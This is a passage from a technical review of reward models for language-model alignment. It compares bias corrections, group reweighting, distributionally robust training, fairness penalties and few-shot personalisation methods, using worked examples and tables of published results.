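An ordinary test set would not reveal the problem either. A typical correction estimates how strongly the scores depend on length in some dataset, then subtracts that effect. On the same dataset, the estimated dependence on length is now zero and the dependence on other features is unchanged, so the correction appears to work. But training on the corrected scores changes the language model's responses, and the estimates no longer hold for the new ones.

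Lamparth and colleagues proved that no measure calculated only on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful bias correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in the set. They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none had enough evidence to show the bias was gone.

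They recommend testing a correction on at least two starting language models, using best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. The developer should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. For a new population, some of its members should also compare responses from before and after the correction, because people may disagree about how confident or agreeable a good response should be.

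### More data and cleaner data

Skywork-Reward-V2 trains on about 26 million curated preference pairs instead of correcting shortcuts one at a time. The Llama version led RewardBench 2 when Fein and colleagues tested it. This is good evidence that a large, carefully filtered dataset can produce a strong general-purpose reward model. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the number of pairs, because the filtering and starting models also differed from those of other reward models.

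Some problems remain at this scale. All three Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested were biased against uncertainty and sensitive to the styles of particular language models. On questions that each model could otherwise answer, the 0.6-billion-parameter version sided with a user's wrong suggestion 43% of the time, compared with 24% for the 8-billion-parameter version from the same Qwen3 family. Both were trained with the same pipeline, so using a larger language model probably reduced this bias, which more data of the same kind had not done.

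Smaller studies suggest that the variety of the data matters more than the number of pairs. Razin and colleagues' reward models trained on RewardMATH judged mathematics almost perfectly but did no better than chance on general chat and code. Le and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data did slightly worse on UltraFeedback than one trained on HelpSteer3, despite having far more training pairs.

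The number of preference pairs can be an especially misleading guide to how well a reward model will work for people outside the annotator pool. Fewer than 20 people annotated data for the Skywork project, so its size comes mostly from the number of prompts and responses. A model can learn from such data which answers are correct, clear or safe, but 20 people cannot represent the range of disagreement in a large population.

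Before buying more data, a developer can train the same model on a tenth, a third and all of the existing preference pairs, then test each version on held-out pairs from the same source and on several other datasets. If accuracy on all the other datasets is still rising as the training set grows, more pairs from the same source should help. If accuracy is rising only on the held-out pairs, the money is better spent on different prompts, responses or annotators.

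### Costs and gains compared

The gains below come from different models and benchmarks, so their sizes are not directly comparable. None of them measures accuracy on a new population whose preferences differ from the annotators'.

| Method | Shift it addresses | Extra cost | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model instead of DPO's implicit score | Changes in wording | A separate model to train | 6.3 points on paraphrased and translated responses, but a loss of 9.9 on mathematics and code (Razin and colleagues) |
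| Pairwise model | Changes in the mix of responses | Up to 120 comparisons to rank 16 responses | Theoretical only (Munos and colleagues) |
| Early stopping | Moving to another dataset | None | 2.3 and 1.5 points on two new datasets (Le and colleagues) |
| L2-SP | Moving to another dataset | A penalty to tune | 2.7 and 4.2 points on the same two datasets (Le and colleagues) |
| Anchoring | Moving to another dataset | About 14% more training time | About 1 point on average over 24 moves, with five losses (Le and colleagues) |
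| GRM | Moving to another dataset | A second training loss | 2.3 points on RewardBench, possibly due in part to different data (Ye and colleagues) |
| Removing a direction from a finished model | Shortcuts based on length, position or uncertainty | A small set of contrasting responses, and no retraining | For length, 0.7 points when choosing among 64 answers, and a loss of 0.8 on RewardBench 2 (Fein and colleagues) |
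| Shortcut-invariant training | Several named shortcuts at once | GPT-4o ratings of the training responses | 3.1 points on RewardBench, but below chance on RM-Bench's hard pairs (Ye and colleagues) |
| More and cleaner data | New prompts and responses, if the data are varied | Collection, filtering and longer training | Strong benchmark results, with no separate estimate for scale |

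## Weighting annotator groups during training

The methods so far count every preference pair equally, whoever judged it. If each annotator's group is known, a developer can instead give some groups more weight. This is useful when every group has supplied some labels, but the groups' shares of the annotator pool don't match the target population or the target shares are unknown.

### Reweighting to a known population

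A developer who knows the target shares multiplies the loss on each label by

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the annotator pool.

In the earlier two-group example, the pool is 80% group 1 and 20% group 2, and the target population is the reverse. Group 1's labels get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and group 2's get 0.8/0.2 = 4. Training then fits the target population's 40% preference for the detailed answer instead of the pool's 70%.

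The correction makes the result noisier, because a small part of the data now has most of the influence. The effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If 800 of 1,000 labels have a weight of 0.25 and the other 200 have a weight of 4, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²), or about 308. If each annotator also gave 20 labels and the intra-annotator correlation is 0.05, the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 158 independent labels.

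| Target shares (group 1 / group 2) | Weights | Effective labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 1 and 1 | 1,000 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.75 and 2 | 800 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.625 and 2.5 | 640 |
| 20 / 80 | 0.25 and 4 | 308 |

Limiting the largest weights reduces the noise but trains the model for a different population. Weighting this pool to 50/50 would keep 640 effective labels, but the detailed answer would still be chosen 55% of the time, while the 20/80 population prefers the other answer.

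Reweighting assumes that a group's annotators resemble its other members and have judged the relevant prompts. It cannot help a group with no annotators in the pool, because there are no labels to reweight. Very small groups are nearly as difficult, because a few people must represent the whole group. If the target population were 10% Sikh, for example, PRISM's three Sikh participants would carry a tenth of the total weight.

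Long training also weakens the effect of group weights. Once a model has memorised its training pairs, the loss on each is close to zero, so multiplying it by a group weight of 4 changes little.

### Training for the worst mix of groups

When the target shares are unknown, a developer can use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the highest loss over a set of plausible populations. In group DRO, the set contains every mix of the known groups. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), a study of prediction from medical tests, notes that the worst mix always consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Group DRO therefore minimises the highest loss of any group.

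Training alternates between two steps. It first updates each group's weight,

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(η × group's current loss),

where η sets the speed of the change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), which deals with questions about financial regulation, describes a variant for preference data that also scales the weights by group size so that small groups are not at a disadvantage.

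In the two-group example, after ordinary training on the pooled data, the detailed answer scores 0.85 higher than the other answer. The average loss is 0.53 for group 1 and 0.95 for group 2. With η = 1, one update moves the weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.72 and 0.28. With small enough steps, training settles at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, where the two answers have equal scores and both groups have a loss of 0.69.

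The robust model therefore gives the two answers the same score. If a tie counts as half an agreement, the model's agreement with group 2 rises from 30% to 50%, but its agreement with group 1 falls from 80% to 50%. In a population with the same group proportions as the pool, accuracy falls from 70% to 50%.

The majority loses less when the groups favour the same answer. If 80% of group 1's choices and 60% of group 2's favour it, the robust score gap is 0.41, so the model still ranks that answer higher, only with less confidence.

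Noise can distort the results of group DRO. Suppose group 1 prefers one of two answers 80% of the time and group 2 is evenly split. No model can get group 2's loss below 0.69, so group DRO gives the answers equal scores, although this barely helps group 2 and discards group 1's preference. A better target is each group's excess loss, which is its loss minus the lowest loss any model could achieve for it. Minimising the larger of the two excess losses gives a score gap of 0.64 here. To estimate the lowest achievable loss, the developer needs several judges from each group for each pair of answers.

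### Newcomers outside the known range

*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) describes group DRO as training over all mixtures of the known groups. Group DRO's guarantee is therefore limited to those mixtures. Mixing groups that choose the detailed answer 80% and 30% of the time can produce any rate between 30% and 80%, but not 10%. The known groups' labels give no information about a new group that chooses the detailed answer 10% of the time.

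With this pair, the model does no worse on the new group than on the others, because a tie agrees with every group half the time. But it still misses a preference that it could predict with 90% accuracy. When the known groups choose the first answer 80% and 60% of the time, the robust model favours that answer, and its loss is at most 0.67 for any mix of the two groups. For a new group that chooses the first answer 10% of the time, the loss is 0.88 and the model agrees with only 10% of choices.

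### Allowing labels and prompts to vary

Other robust methods cover any data within a chosen distance of the training data, not only mixes of known groups. In preference learning, most of these methods train the language model directly with a form of DPO, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) trained reward models in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. For a small batch of pairs, their method finds the weights that give the highest loss within a distance ρ of equal weighting. With ten pairs and ρ = 0.2, this moves all the weight from the two easiest pairs to the hardest one, which then counts three times as much as usual.

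A 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model trained this way on 400,000 pairs scored 72.9% on RewardBench at ρ = 0.2, compared with 72.3% for ordinary training, a difference within the variation between runs. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chat. Larger values of ρ lowered the average score sharply, to 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4% at ρ = 1, where all the weight goes to the hardest pair in each batch, which may simply be mislabeled.

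Mandal and colleagues also trained language models with a robust form of DPO. At ρ = 0.4, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4% on one new dataset but fell from 69.2% to 68.5% on another. A developer would need data from the target population to choose ρ, and having that data may reduce the need for robust training.

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) trained only language models. One of their methods, KLDPO, weights each pair in proportion to e^(loss/T), so lowering T shifts more weight to high-loss pairs. At T = 1, a pair with a loss of 1.21 gets 2.3 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.36.

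They first tested KLDPO on simulated preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear. As the test preferences moved toward anger, ordinary DPO got much worse, while KLDPO stayed stable. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, KLDPO scored 75% on a test of following instructions, compared with 62% for ordinary DPO, and 22% on difficult mathematics, compared with 3%. DPO models an eighth of that size scored 6% to 8% on the same mathematics, so a poor baseline may explain part of the mathematics gain.

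Robustness also requires more data. Xu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error in the trained model's parameters. This limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, compared with the square root for ordinary DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels instead of four. They leave open whether a better proof could close this gap.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that methods like these are too cautious because they also prepare for very unlikely prompts and responses. Their alternative, DPO-PRO, allows only the labels to vary. If a share q of annotators prefers the first response, the worst case moves that share against the model's current preference by

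√(ρ · q · (1 − q)).

With q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the share falls to 0.555, and the best score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.22. The model becomes less confident about contested pairs but stays confident about unanimous ones. With one judge per pair, q is always 0 or 1, so the method reduces to ordinary DPO unless the developer softens the labels first.

Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on preferences generated by a reward model and used GPT-4o-mini to judge its responses. Without added noise, models trained with DPO-PRO beat the dataset's chosen responses in 40% to 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the 44% for ordinary DPO. DPO-PRO did better only in the "high noise" condition, with 28% to 29% against 27%. That condition flips each preference with a probability of 60%, so most labels are reversed and a method can do better just by learning less from them.

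### The three-level method

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, October 2026) combines three kinds of robustness in one form of DPO. The group weights can move a limited distance from their training shares. To simulate prompt shift, training applies the small changes to each prompt's numerical representation that raise the loss most. The method also allows for a share ρ of labels to be wrong, which stops the score gap from growing without limit. With ρ = 0.05, the best gap is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.

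The language model tests used simulated preferences about emotional text. The six groups were clusters of similar prompts and responses, not groups of people. The table shows Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy on the worst-served group.

| Training method | After a change in group shares | After group, prompt and label shifts together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Group weights only | 76.8% | 76.1% |
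| Prompt changes only | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| All three levels | 81.7% | 79.9% |

Group weighting alone barely helped, even when only the group shares changed. Most of the gain came from the prompt changes. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, group weighting again made almost no difference to the worst-served group in these two tests. The groups came from clustering text, so their preferences may have differed little. Weighting might do more for groups of people who really disagree.

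| Method | What it trains | What can vary | Source of the training preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust reward training (Mandal and colleagues) | Reward model, with separate versions for language models | Weights on individual pairs | Public preference data, with no annotator groups |
| KLDPO (Xu and colleagues) | Language model | The whole dataset | Simulated |
| DPO-PRO (Kim and colleagues) | Language model | Labels only | A reward model or an AI judge |
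| TPO (Jian and Yang) | Language model | Group shares, prompts and labels | Simulated |

None of these experiments trained on data from one group of real people and tested on data from another, so a developer should compare any of these methods with simple reweighting before adopting it.

### Separate reward models for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains one reward model per group and then tunes a single language model to maximise

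the lowest value, over all groups, of [expected r for the group − τ · KL(new model, starting model)].

Each stage of training focuses on the group that the current responses suit least. *MPO* (2025) shows that this method generalises the simpler practice of summing the groups' scores with fixed weights.

The groups' scores may not be comparable. Adding 10 to every score in group 2's model changes none of its predictions but could prevent group 2 from ever counting as the worst off. A developer can remove the arbitrary constant by measuring each group's gain over the starting model's responses. The scales may still differ, because a group that chooses less consistently will have smaller score gaps.

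Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, raise a different objection. Separate models waste what the groups have in common, and a small group has too few labels to train a good model alone. Their reward model for group g is

r_g(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), B · w_g⟩,

where everyone's labels help to train the shared layer B, which picks out a few useful features, and w_g says how much group g values each one. Their limit on the error shrinks with the square root of the total number of labels, instead of the number from one group. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 labels, that is a tenfold improvement on paper. In practice the advantage should be smaller, since w_g still depends on the group's own labels.

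They simulated a majority and a minority with different tastes in film reviews and in solutions to school mathematics problems. In mathematics, for example, the majority mostly valued brevity, while the minority mostly valued guiding questions. The table shows how well the tuned language models' responses suited the minority.

| Minority's share of labels | Reviews: separate | Reviews: shared | Mathematics: separate | Mathematics: shared |
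|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Models tuned on the true simulated preferences scored 0.81 and 0.41. The shared layer helped most when the minority was small. The gain of "up to 20%" that Mukherjee and colleagues report comes from the mathematics task at a 5% minority share. At 15% and 20%, separate models did better on mathematics. The separate models' score fell from the 1% share to the 5% share before rising, so the results may vary a lot between training runs.

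*PAFO* shares information more simply, by training a reward model on everyone's labels and then training a copy further on the minority's labels alone. The copy keeps what it learned from the majority unless the minority's labels contradict it.

### Penalising unequal treatment

A developer can also write fairness into the training loss. Li and colleagues followed their audit with a repair method called FaRM, which further trains a finished reward model on pairs of answers that language models wrote in the role of different groups. The loss for answers a and b is

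(1 − λ) · (r(a) − r(b))² + λ · (squared distance from the original weights).

The first term makes the two scores more equal, and the second limits how far the model changes.

For a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model, the average disparity in agreement on PRISM fell from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points. The model's average score on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning fell from 90.9 to 82.3. Li and colleagues call this drop a slight compromise, but 8.6 points is a large loss for a reward model.

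The first term is lowest when the model gives every answer the same score, so some of the improvement may come from the model getting worse for everyone. They say agreement rose for poorly served groups, but an average disparity doesn't measure how much. They also chose the best value of λ using the test data, which makes the result look better than it is.

Another approach is a fairness constraint that limits the difference between the groups' losses. In the two-group example, group 2's loss exceeds group 1's by half the score gap, so capping the difference at 0.1 lowers the score gap from 0.85 to 0.2. The predicted probabilities then fit group 2 better, but the detailed answer still scores higher, so agreement stays at 80% for group 1 and 30% for group 2. Each group's agreement rate therefore needs to be checked separately from its loss.

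### Who should decide when groups disagree

If one ranking has to be used for everyone, someone has to choose how to combine the groups' preferences, and collecting more labels cannot settle that choice.

The argument for using the average is that it counts every person equally. A developer follows this principle by reweighting annotator groups to match their shares of the target population and then training as usual. The drawback is that a minority's preferences can lose on every prompt where the groups disagree.

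MaxMin-RLHF bases its alternative on the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which gives priority to the worst-off. This protects minorities, but a group with 1% of the population can then influence the result as much as one with half. Whoever defines the groups also has great power over the result. If the developer in the two-group example divided annotators by age, and age had nothing to do with their preferences, every age group would choose the detailed answer 70% of the time. Group DRO would then leave the score gap at 0.85, which would not help group 2.

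Some methods combine the two principles. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes work by Latham and Moharrami that maximises the whole population's welfare while keeping protected groups above a fixed minimum. The paper's own method compares each group's welfare with the highest welfare that group could get from any fixed lottery over responses. This should reduce how much a group that is hard to please can lower the welfare of other groups.

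A third option is to use a voting rule, and ordinary pooled training already uses one, the Borda count. Voting doesn't require comparing scores between groups, but it ignores how strongly people feel, and majority voting protects minorities no better than averaging does. A proportional lottery gives minorities some influence by showing each group's favourite response with probability equal to the group's share of the population.

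For the detailed and short answers, with a population that is 80% group 1, the options compare as follows.

| Rule | Response shown | Agreement with group 1 | Agreement with group 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average or majority vote | Detailed | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Worst-off group first | Either, with equal chance | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Proportional lottery | Detailed 80% of the time | 68% | 38% | 62% |
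| A separate score for each group | Each group's favourite | 80% | 70% | 78% |

For most products, a reasonable default is to maximize average agreement while requiring a minimum for each group. This limits the harm to minorities without letting the smallest or noisiest group control the result. The developer should set the minimum before training and publish each group's agreement rate. But when groups want opposite things, as in this example, any one ranking will fail one of them. Using a separate score for each group raises agreement with group 2 to 70% and leaves group 1 at 80%, but it requires information about the person asking.

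## Adapting to a new annotator or group from a few labels

Few-shot adaptation fits a reward model to a new person or group using a handful of their own labels, which are the most direct information about what they prefer.

Five or ten labels are too few to retrain a model with billions of parameters. Few-shot methods therefore learn nearly all parameters from earlier annotators' labels and fit only a few to the new annotator's labels.

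### Shared features and personal weights

The simplest approach gives each person u their own weights, w_u, on features that everyone shares, as SharedRep-RLHF does for groups:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 · φ₁(x, y) + w_u2 · φ₂(x, y) + …

Here φ(x, y) is a short list of scores, often 2 to 20 of them, that a network computes from the language model's thousands of numbers. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), whose method is known as PReF, both use this form.

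The developer first fits φ and every annotator's weights together, using the ordinary preference loss and a record of who gave each label. To adapt to a new annotator, the developer freezes φ and fits only that annotator's weights, w_u.

The first step can go wrong because many combinations of φ and w_u give the same scores, such as when one is doubled and the other halved. Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied a lot between training runs until they penalised large weights and started from a rough factorisation of the table of people and pairs. This starting point works best when several people have judged the same pairs, which is not the case in PRISM.

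Suppose φ scores only brevity and warmth, and a newcomer called Carla judges five pairs.

| Pairs | How response A differs from B | Carla's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Briefer by 1 unit, equally warm | A twice, B once |
| 2 | Warmer by 1 unit, equally brief | A both times |

PReF chooses the weights that minimise

sum of the five losses + (β/2) · (w₁² + w₂²).

With β = 1, Carla's weights are 0.29 for brevity and 0.67 for warmth. If she then chooses between a brief, cold reply and a longer, warm one, the warm reply scores 0.39 higher, so the model predicts a 60% chance that she picks it. Without the penalty, the warmth weight would grow without limit because both choices went the same way, and the model's predictions about her taste would approach certainty from only two labels.

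### Choosing which pairs to ask about

PReF also picks the next pair to show. For a pair whose responses differ by d in their features, the uncertainty in the predicted score gap is proportional to

√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = β · I + sum over earlier pairs of p(1 − p) · d dᵀ.

Here p is the model's predicted probability for an earlier pair, and I is the identity matrix. After Carla's five labels, the uncertainty is 0.76 for a pair that differs by one unit of brevity and 0.83 for one that differs by one unit of warmth. The next question should therefore compare two replies that differ mainly in warmth, and PReF uses a language model to write them.

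Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to set the weights. In tests where language models simulated users, five labels were enough to beat a standard reward model. In a test with real people, responses tuned to each person beat GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. It is unclear how much of that advantage came from tuning to each person's taste, because a single shared reward model can also improve on a model's default responses.

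### When the shared features miss something

Suppose Carla cares only about whether a reply cites its sources, which φ doesn't measure. If the warmer reply cited sources in both warmth pairs, the fit would still give warmth a weight of 0.67. On new pairs where warmth and citing sources are unrelated, the model would predict her preference correctly half the time. With two pairs, the reply that cites sources will be the warmer one in both, or the less warm one in both, half the time by chance.

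More labels would shrink the misleading weight toward zero, but accuracy would stay near 50%. The developer would have to learn a better φ from people who differ in how much they care about sources.

LoRe also requires its weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so a new annotator's score is always a weighted average of the shared scores. If all the shared scores reward brevity, LoRe can't represent someone who prefers long replies, whereas PReF can by giving those scores negative weights.

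Features also need to be distinct from each other. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with 20 small scoring layers, called experts, and a router that weights them according to the prompt. They penalised experts whose scores rose and fell together, and encouraged the router to rely on a few experts at a time. The training data was ordinary preference pairs, with no record of who judged them.

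With the experts frozen, refitting only the router on 50 examples of a preference for one attribute, such as humour or scientific rigour, raised average accuracy by 25.8 points to 72.1%. With the same design but without the penalties, accuracy rose by 9.6 points to 53.5%. Five examples were enough for a gain of about 14 points.

Such gains are unusually easy on this dataset because the preferred response in its constructed pairs changes with the attribute. Accuracy on humour started at 30%, so the router could gain a lot just by learning to reverse its usual choice. On simulated users with more ordinary preferences, the gain was 2.5 points, and two conventional versions of the model lost 0.7 and 0.9 points.

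### Inferring a profile in one pass

Fitting weights for each newcomer takes a separate optimisation. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced VPL, which avoids this by training a network called an encoder. The encoder reads all of a person's labels and outputs a list of numbers that describes the person, which the reward model takes as an extra input. Training adds noise to these descriptions so that the reward model also learns to give sensible scores for descriptions between those of the people in the training data.

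*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines an encoder with shared features. Its method, VRF, adapts to a new annotator in four steps.

1. The encoder turns each label into a mean and a variance on 64 dimensions. The mean is its estimate of the person's taste, and the variance is how unsure that estimate is.
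2. VRF averages the means, weighting each by 1/variance. If two labels give means of 1 and 3 with variances of 1 and 3, the result has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75.
3. It measures the distance from this profile to each of 8 or 12 typical profiles learned in training, and gives nearer ones more weight. With two typical profiles at squared distances of 0.2 and 1.2, the weights would be 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1.
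4. Each typical profile has its own scoring function. The newcomer's reward model is the weighted average of these functions.

The variance in the second step doesn't depend on how far apart the means are. Two conflicting labels therefore produce a profile with lower variance than either would alone, unless the encoder gives them larger variances to begin with.

Lee and colleagues compared VRF with a pooled reward model and several personalized ones. One of these, PAL, represents each person as a blend of a few typical people and scores responses by their distance from that blend. Each cell gives accuracy for people whose labels were in the training data, then for unseen people.

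| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated) | Reddit TL;DR (real) | PRISM (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels per unseen person | 9 | 50 | About 10 |
| Pooled model | 90.3% / 90.5% | 61.5% / 60.4% | 60.0% / 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.4% / 86.9% | 58.7% / 56.7% | 59.6% / 58.8% |
| PAL | 88.8% / 89.3% | 61.7% / 60.6% | 60.8% / 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.4% / 88.6% | 62.3% / 61.0% | 60.4% / 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.6% / 95.1% | 63.3% / 62.4% | 62.1% / 61.6% |

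PReF scored 94.4% on simulated users in the training data but only 81.1% on unseen ones, well below the pooled model. Accuracy on users seen in training is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on new users.

VRF's lead over PAL on PRISM was largest, at 1.9 points, when each newcomer supplied a single label. VRF also reduced the average gap between predicted and actual percentages on PRISM to 2.7 points, from 8.4 with the pooled model, but it didn't reduce the gap on Reddit TL;DR when training used 150 labels per person. VRF sets a newcomer's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 for methods that run an optimisation, though all the methods first have to run the language model over the newcomer's labels.

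### Learning where to start

When a new annotator has given only a few labels, the starting values of their weights strongly influence the result. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns these starting values with a method called Meta Reward Modeling, which treats each training annotator as if they were new.

The method splits each annotator's labels, with 10% for adaptation and 90% for checking. An inner loop begins at the shared weights w₀ and takes one step to reduce the loss on the first part:

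w_u = w₀ − α · (gradient of the loss at w₀),

where α sets the size of the step. An outer loop measures the loss of the adapted weights on the second part. It then changes both w₀ and φ so that the same single step would have worked better. The outer loop gives more weight to people whose loss is still high after adaptation.

If training has found starting weights of 1.0 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, one step with α = 0.5 on Carla's five labels moves them to 0.90 and 0.65. The model now gives the brief, cold reply a 56% chance of being preferred, while PReF's fit, which pulls the weights toward zero, predicted that she would prefer the warm one. Both methods use the same labels, so the prediction depends on what the developer assumes about people in general.

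The following results are averages over 20 random splits of the annotators. The PRISM data covers 1,287 people with about six conversations each. Half of each person's conversations were used for adaptation and half for testing. On Reddit TL;DR, training used 150 labels per person, and each new annotator supplied 50.

| Method | PRISM, seen / unseen | Reddit TL;DR, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, no further training | 59.5% / 59.5% | 62.6% / 62.6% |
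| Pooled model | 64.3% / 64.2% | 68.1% / 68.2% |
| VPL | 64.6% / 64.0% | 67.7% / 67.9% |
| PAL | 61.7% / 61.4% | 66.3% / 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.0% / 63.1% | 68.5% / 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.8% / 64.9% | 69.0% / 69.5% |

Meta Reward Modeling reached 65.2% on PRISM and 69.8% on Reddit for unseen people when it used representations from a newer Skywork model. The pooled model didn't use those representations, so the table gives the fair comparison, in which Meta Reward Modeling beats the pooled model by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.3 on Reddit.

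Removing the two-loop training lowered accuracy on unseen PRISM participants from 64.9% to 63.1%, and removing the extra weight on people whose preferences are hard to learn lowered it to 64.5%. Accuracy rose as newcomers supplied more labels, but no ablation tested the starting weights without adaptation. Some of the gain could therefore come from a better shared model rather than from adaptation.

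Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the tenth of unseen PRISM participants on whom the model did worst. It was 37.9% with the two-loop training and 36.1% without it. Chance alone could produce a figure this low, although they describe these people as hard to learn. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had ten test pairs, the worst tenth would average about 37%.

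### Reading the labels as examples

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can also take a newcomer's labels as part of its input and adapt without changing any weights. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a simple version with one attention layer. Its prediction for a new pair is

predicted score gap = average over the newcomer's labels of [choice × similarity to the new pair],

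where each choice is +1 or −1 and training determines how the model measures similarity.

For some people, this prediction provably remains wrong even with unlimited labels, because choices understate strong preferences. Suppose each labelled pair differs by one unit on one feature, and each choice is scored as +1 or -1. A person whose weight on that feature is 1 has an average choice of 0.46. A person whose weight is 3 has an average of 0.91, only about twice as large. A similarity measure that is right for weights of 1 will therefore treat a weight of 3 as 1.96.

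This can reverse a ranking. For someone with weights of 3 and 1, a reply that is 1 unit better on the first feature and 2.5 units worse on the second should win by 0.5, but the model predicts it will lose by 0.54.

Sun and colleagues conclude that binary choices are not enough for this kind of adaptation, but their proof supports this only for a model with a fixed, linear measure of similarity. PReF's logistic regression can recover the weights from binary choices alone, given enough varied pairs.

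Their remedy is to record how long each choice took. In a standard model of decision-making, people choose faster when the difference matters more to them, and

average choice / average response time = 2 × score gap.

For score gaps of 1 and 3, the ratios are 2 and 6, so the distortion disappears. However, the theory relies on averaging judgments of the same pair from many people with identical preferences, which isn't possible with a single new annotator.

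The researchers tested GPT-2, a small language model, on choices that 42 real people made between pairs of snack lotteries. They held some participants out as a new group and varied the number of labels in the input.

| Labels in the input | Similar to training: choices only | Similar to training: with times | New group: choices only | New group: with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.6% | 63.3% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
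| 8 | 67.9% | 68.1% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 71.0% | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Using response times improved results for the new group by 7.4 points with 16 labels. But the features were each participant's own ratings of the foods, so the model already had a lot of information about each person's preferences. Participants also didn't have to read long texts before choosing. The experiment is a good reason to record response times, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on AI responses.

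### Smaller gains on real people

VRF beat the pooled model on unseen people by 4.6 points for PersonalLLM's simulated users, 2.0 for Reddit annotators and 1.4 for PRISM participants. It removed about half of the pooled model's errors on the simulated users and about one in 28 on PRISM.

PersonalLLM's simulation suits these methods unusually well. It creates each user by drawing random weights for ten existing reward models and summing their weighted scores. This is exactly the form w_u · φ, so a method based on shared features can in principle fit every user perfectly. The simulated users also never contradict themselves, and each test pair consists of the responses that the user scores highest and lowest out of eight.

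Real people are less consistent, which lowers the highest accuracy any personal model could reach. If that limit were 75% on PRISM, the pooled model would be 14.8 points below it, and VRF would close about a tenth of the gap. In that case, inconsistency alone would not explain why the gains are so small.

Real annotators may also differ less from each other than the simulated ones. The 4.6-point gain came from the most varied version of PersonalLLM, in which most users each follow a single reward model. In the most uniform version, the gain fell to 1.8 points, close to the gains on real people. A small gain would also fit the earlier result that returning PRISM participants only marginally preferred a language model tuned to their own ratings over one tuned to everyone's.

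The choice of starting model mattered more than personalisation. On Reddit TL;DR, VRF scored 62.4% on unseen people when it started from a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 62.6% without any training on these annotators, and 68.2% after pooled training. The two projects divided the data differently, but the gap of about six points between VRF and the pooled model is still a good reason to improve the shared model before adding personal weights to it.

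### Partial pooling of ratings

When newcomers give ratings instead of choices, a simpler correction is available. The lines that Raj fitted to each PRISM participant's ratings rely on partial pooling. A line's slope is the number of rating points that person adds when the reward model's score rises by 1. Partial pooling combines each person's estimated slope with the population's average:

pooled slope = ω · own slope + (1 − ω) · population slope, with ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

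Here τ² is how much true slopes vary between people, and V is the uncertainty in this person's estimate.

Suppose someone's estimated slope is 20, the population's is 10, τ² is 16 and V is 48. Then ω, the weight on the person's own slope, is 16/(16 + 48), or 0.25, and the pooled slope is 12.5. With ten times as many labels, V falls to 4.8, ω rises to 0.77 and the pooled slope becomes 17.7. The same formula applies to the line's intercept, which captures how generously someone rates.

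Partial pooling cut the typical error on PRISM by 8.58% compared with using one line for everyone, and fitting separate lines without pooling cut it by 7.02%. Most of the benefit came from adjusting for how generously people rate, since pooling only the heights of the lines cut the error by 7.46%. When Raj fitted the lines on earlier ratings and predicted later ones, the reduction was still 7.55%.

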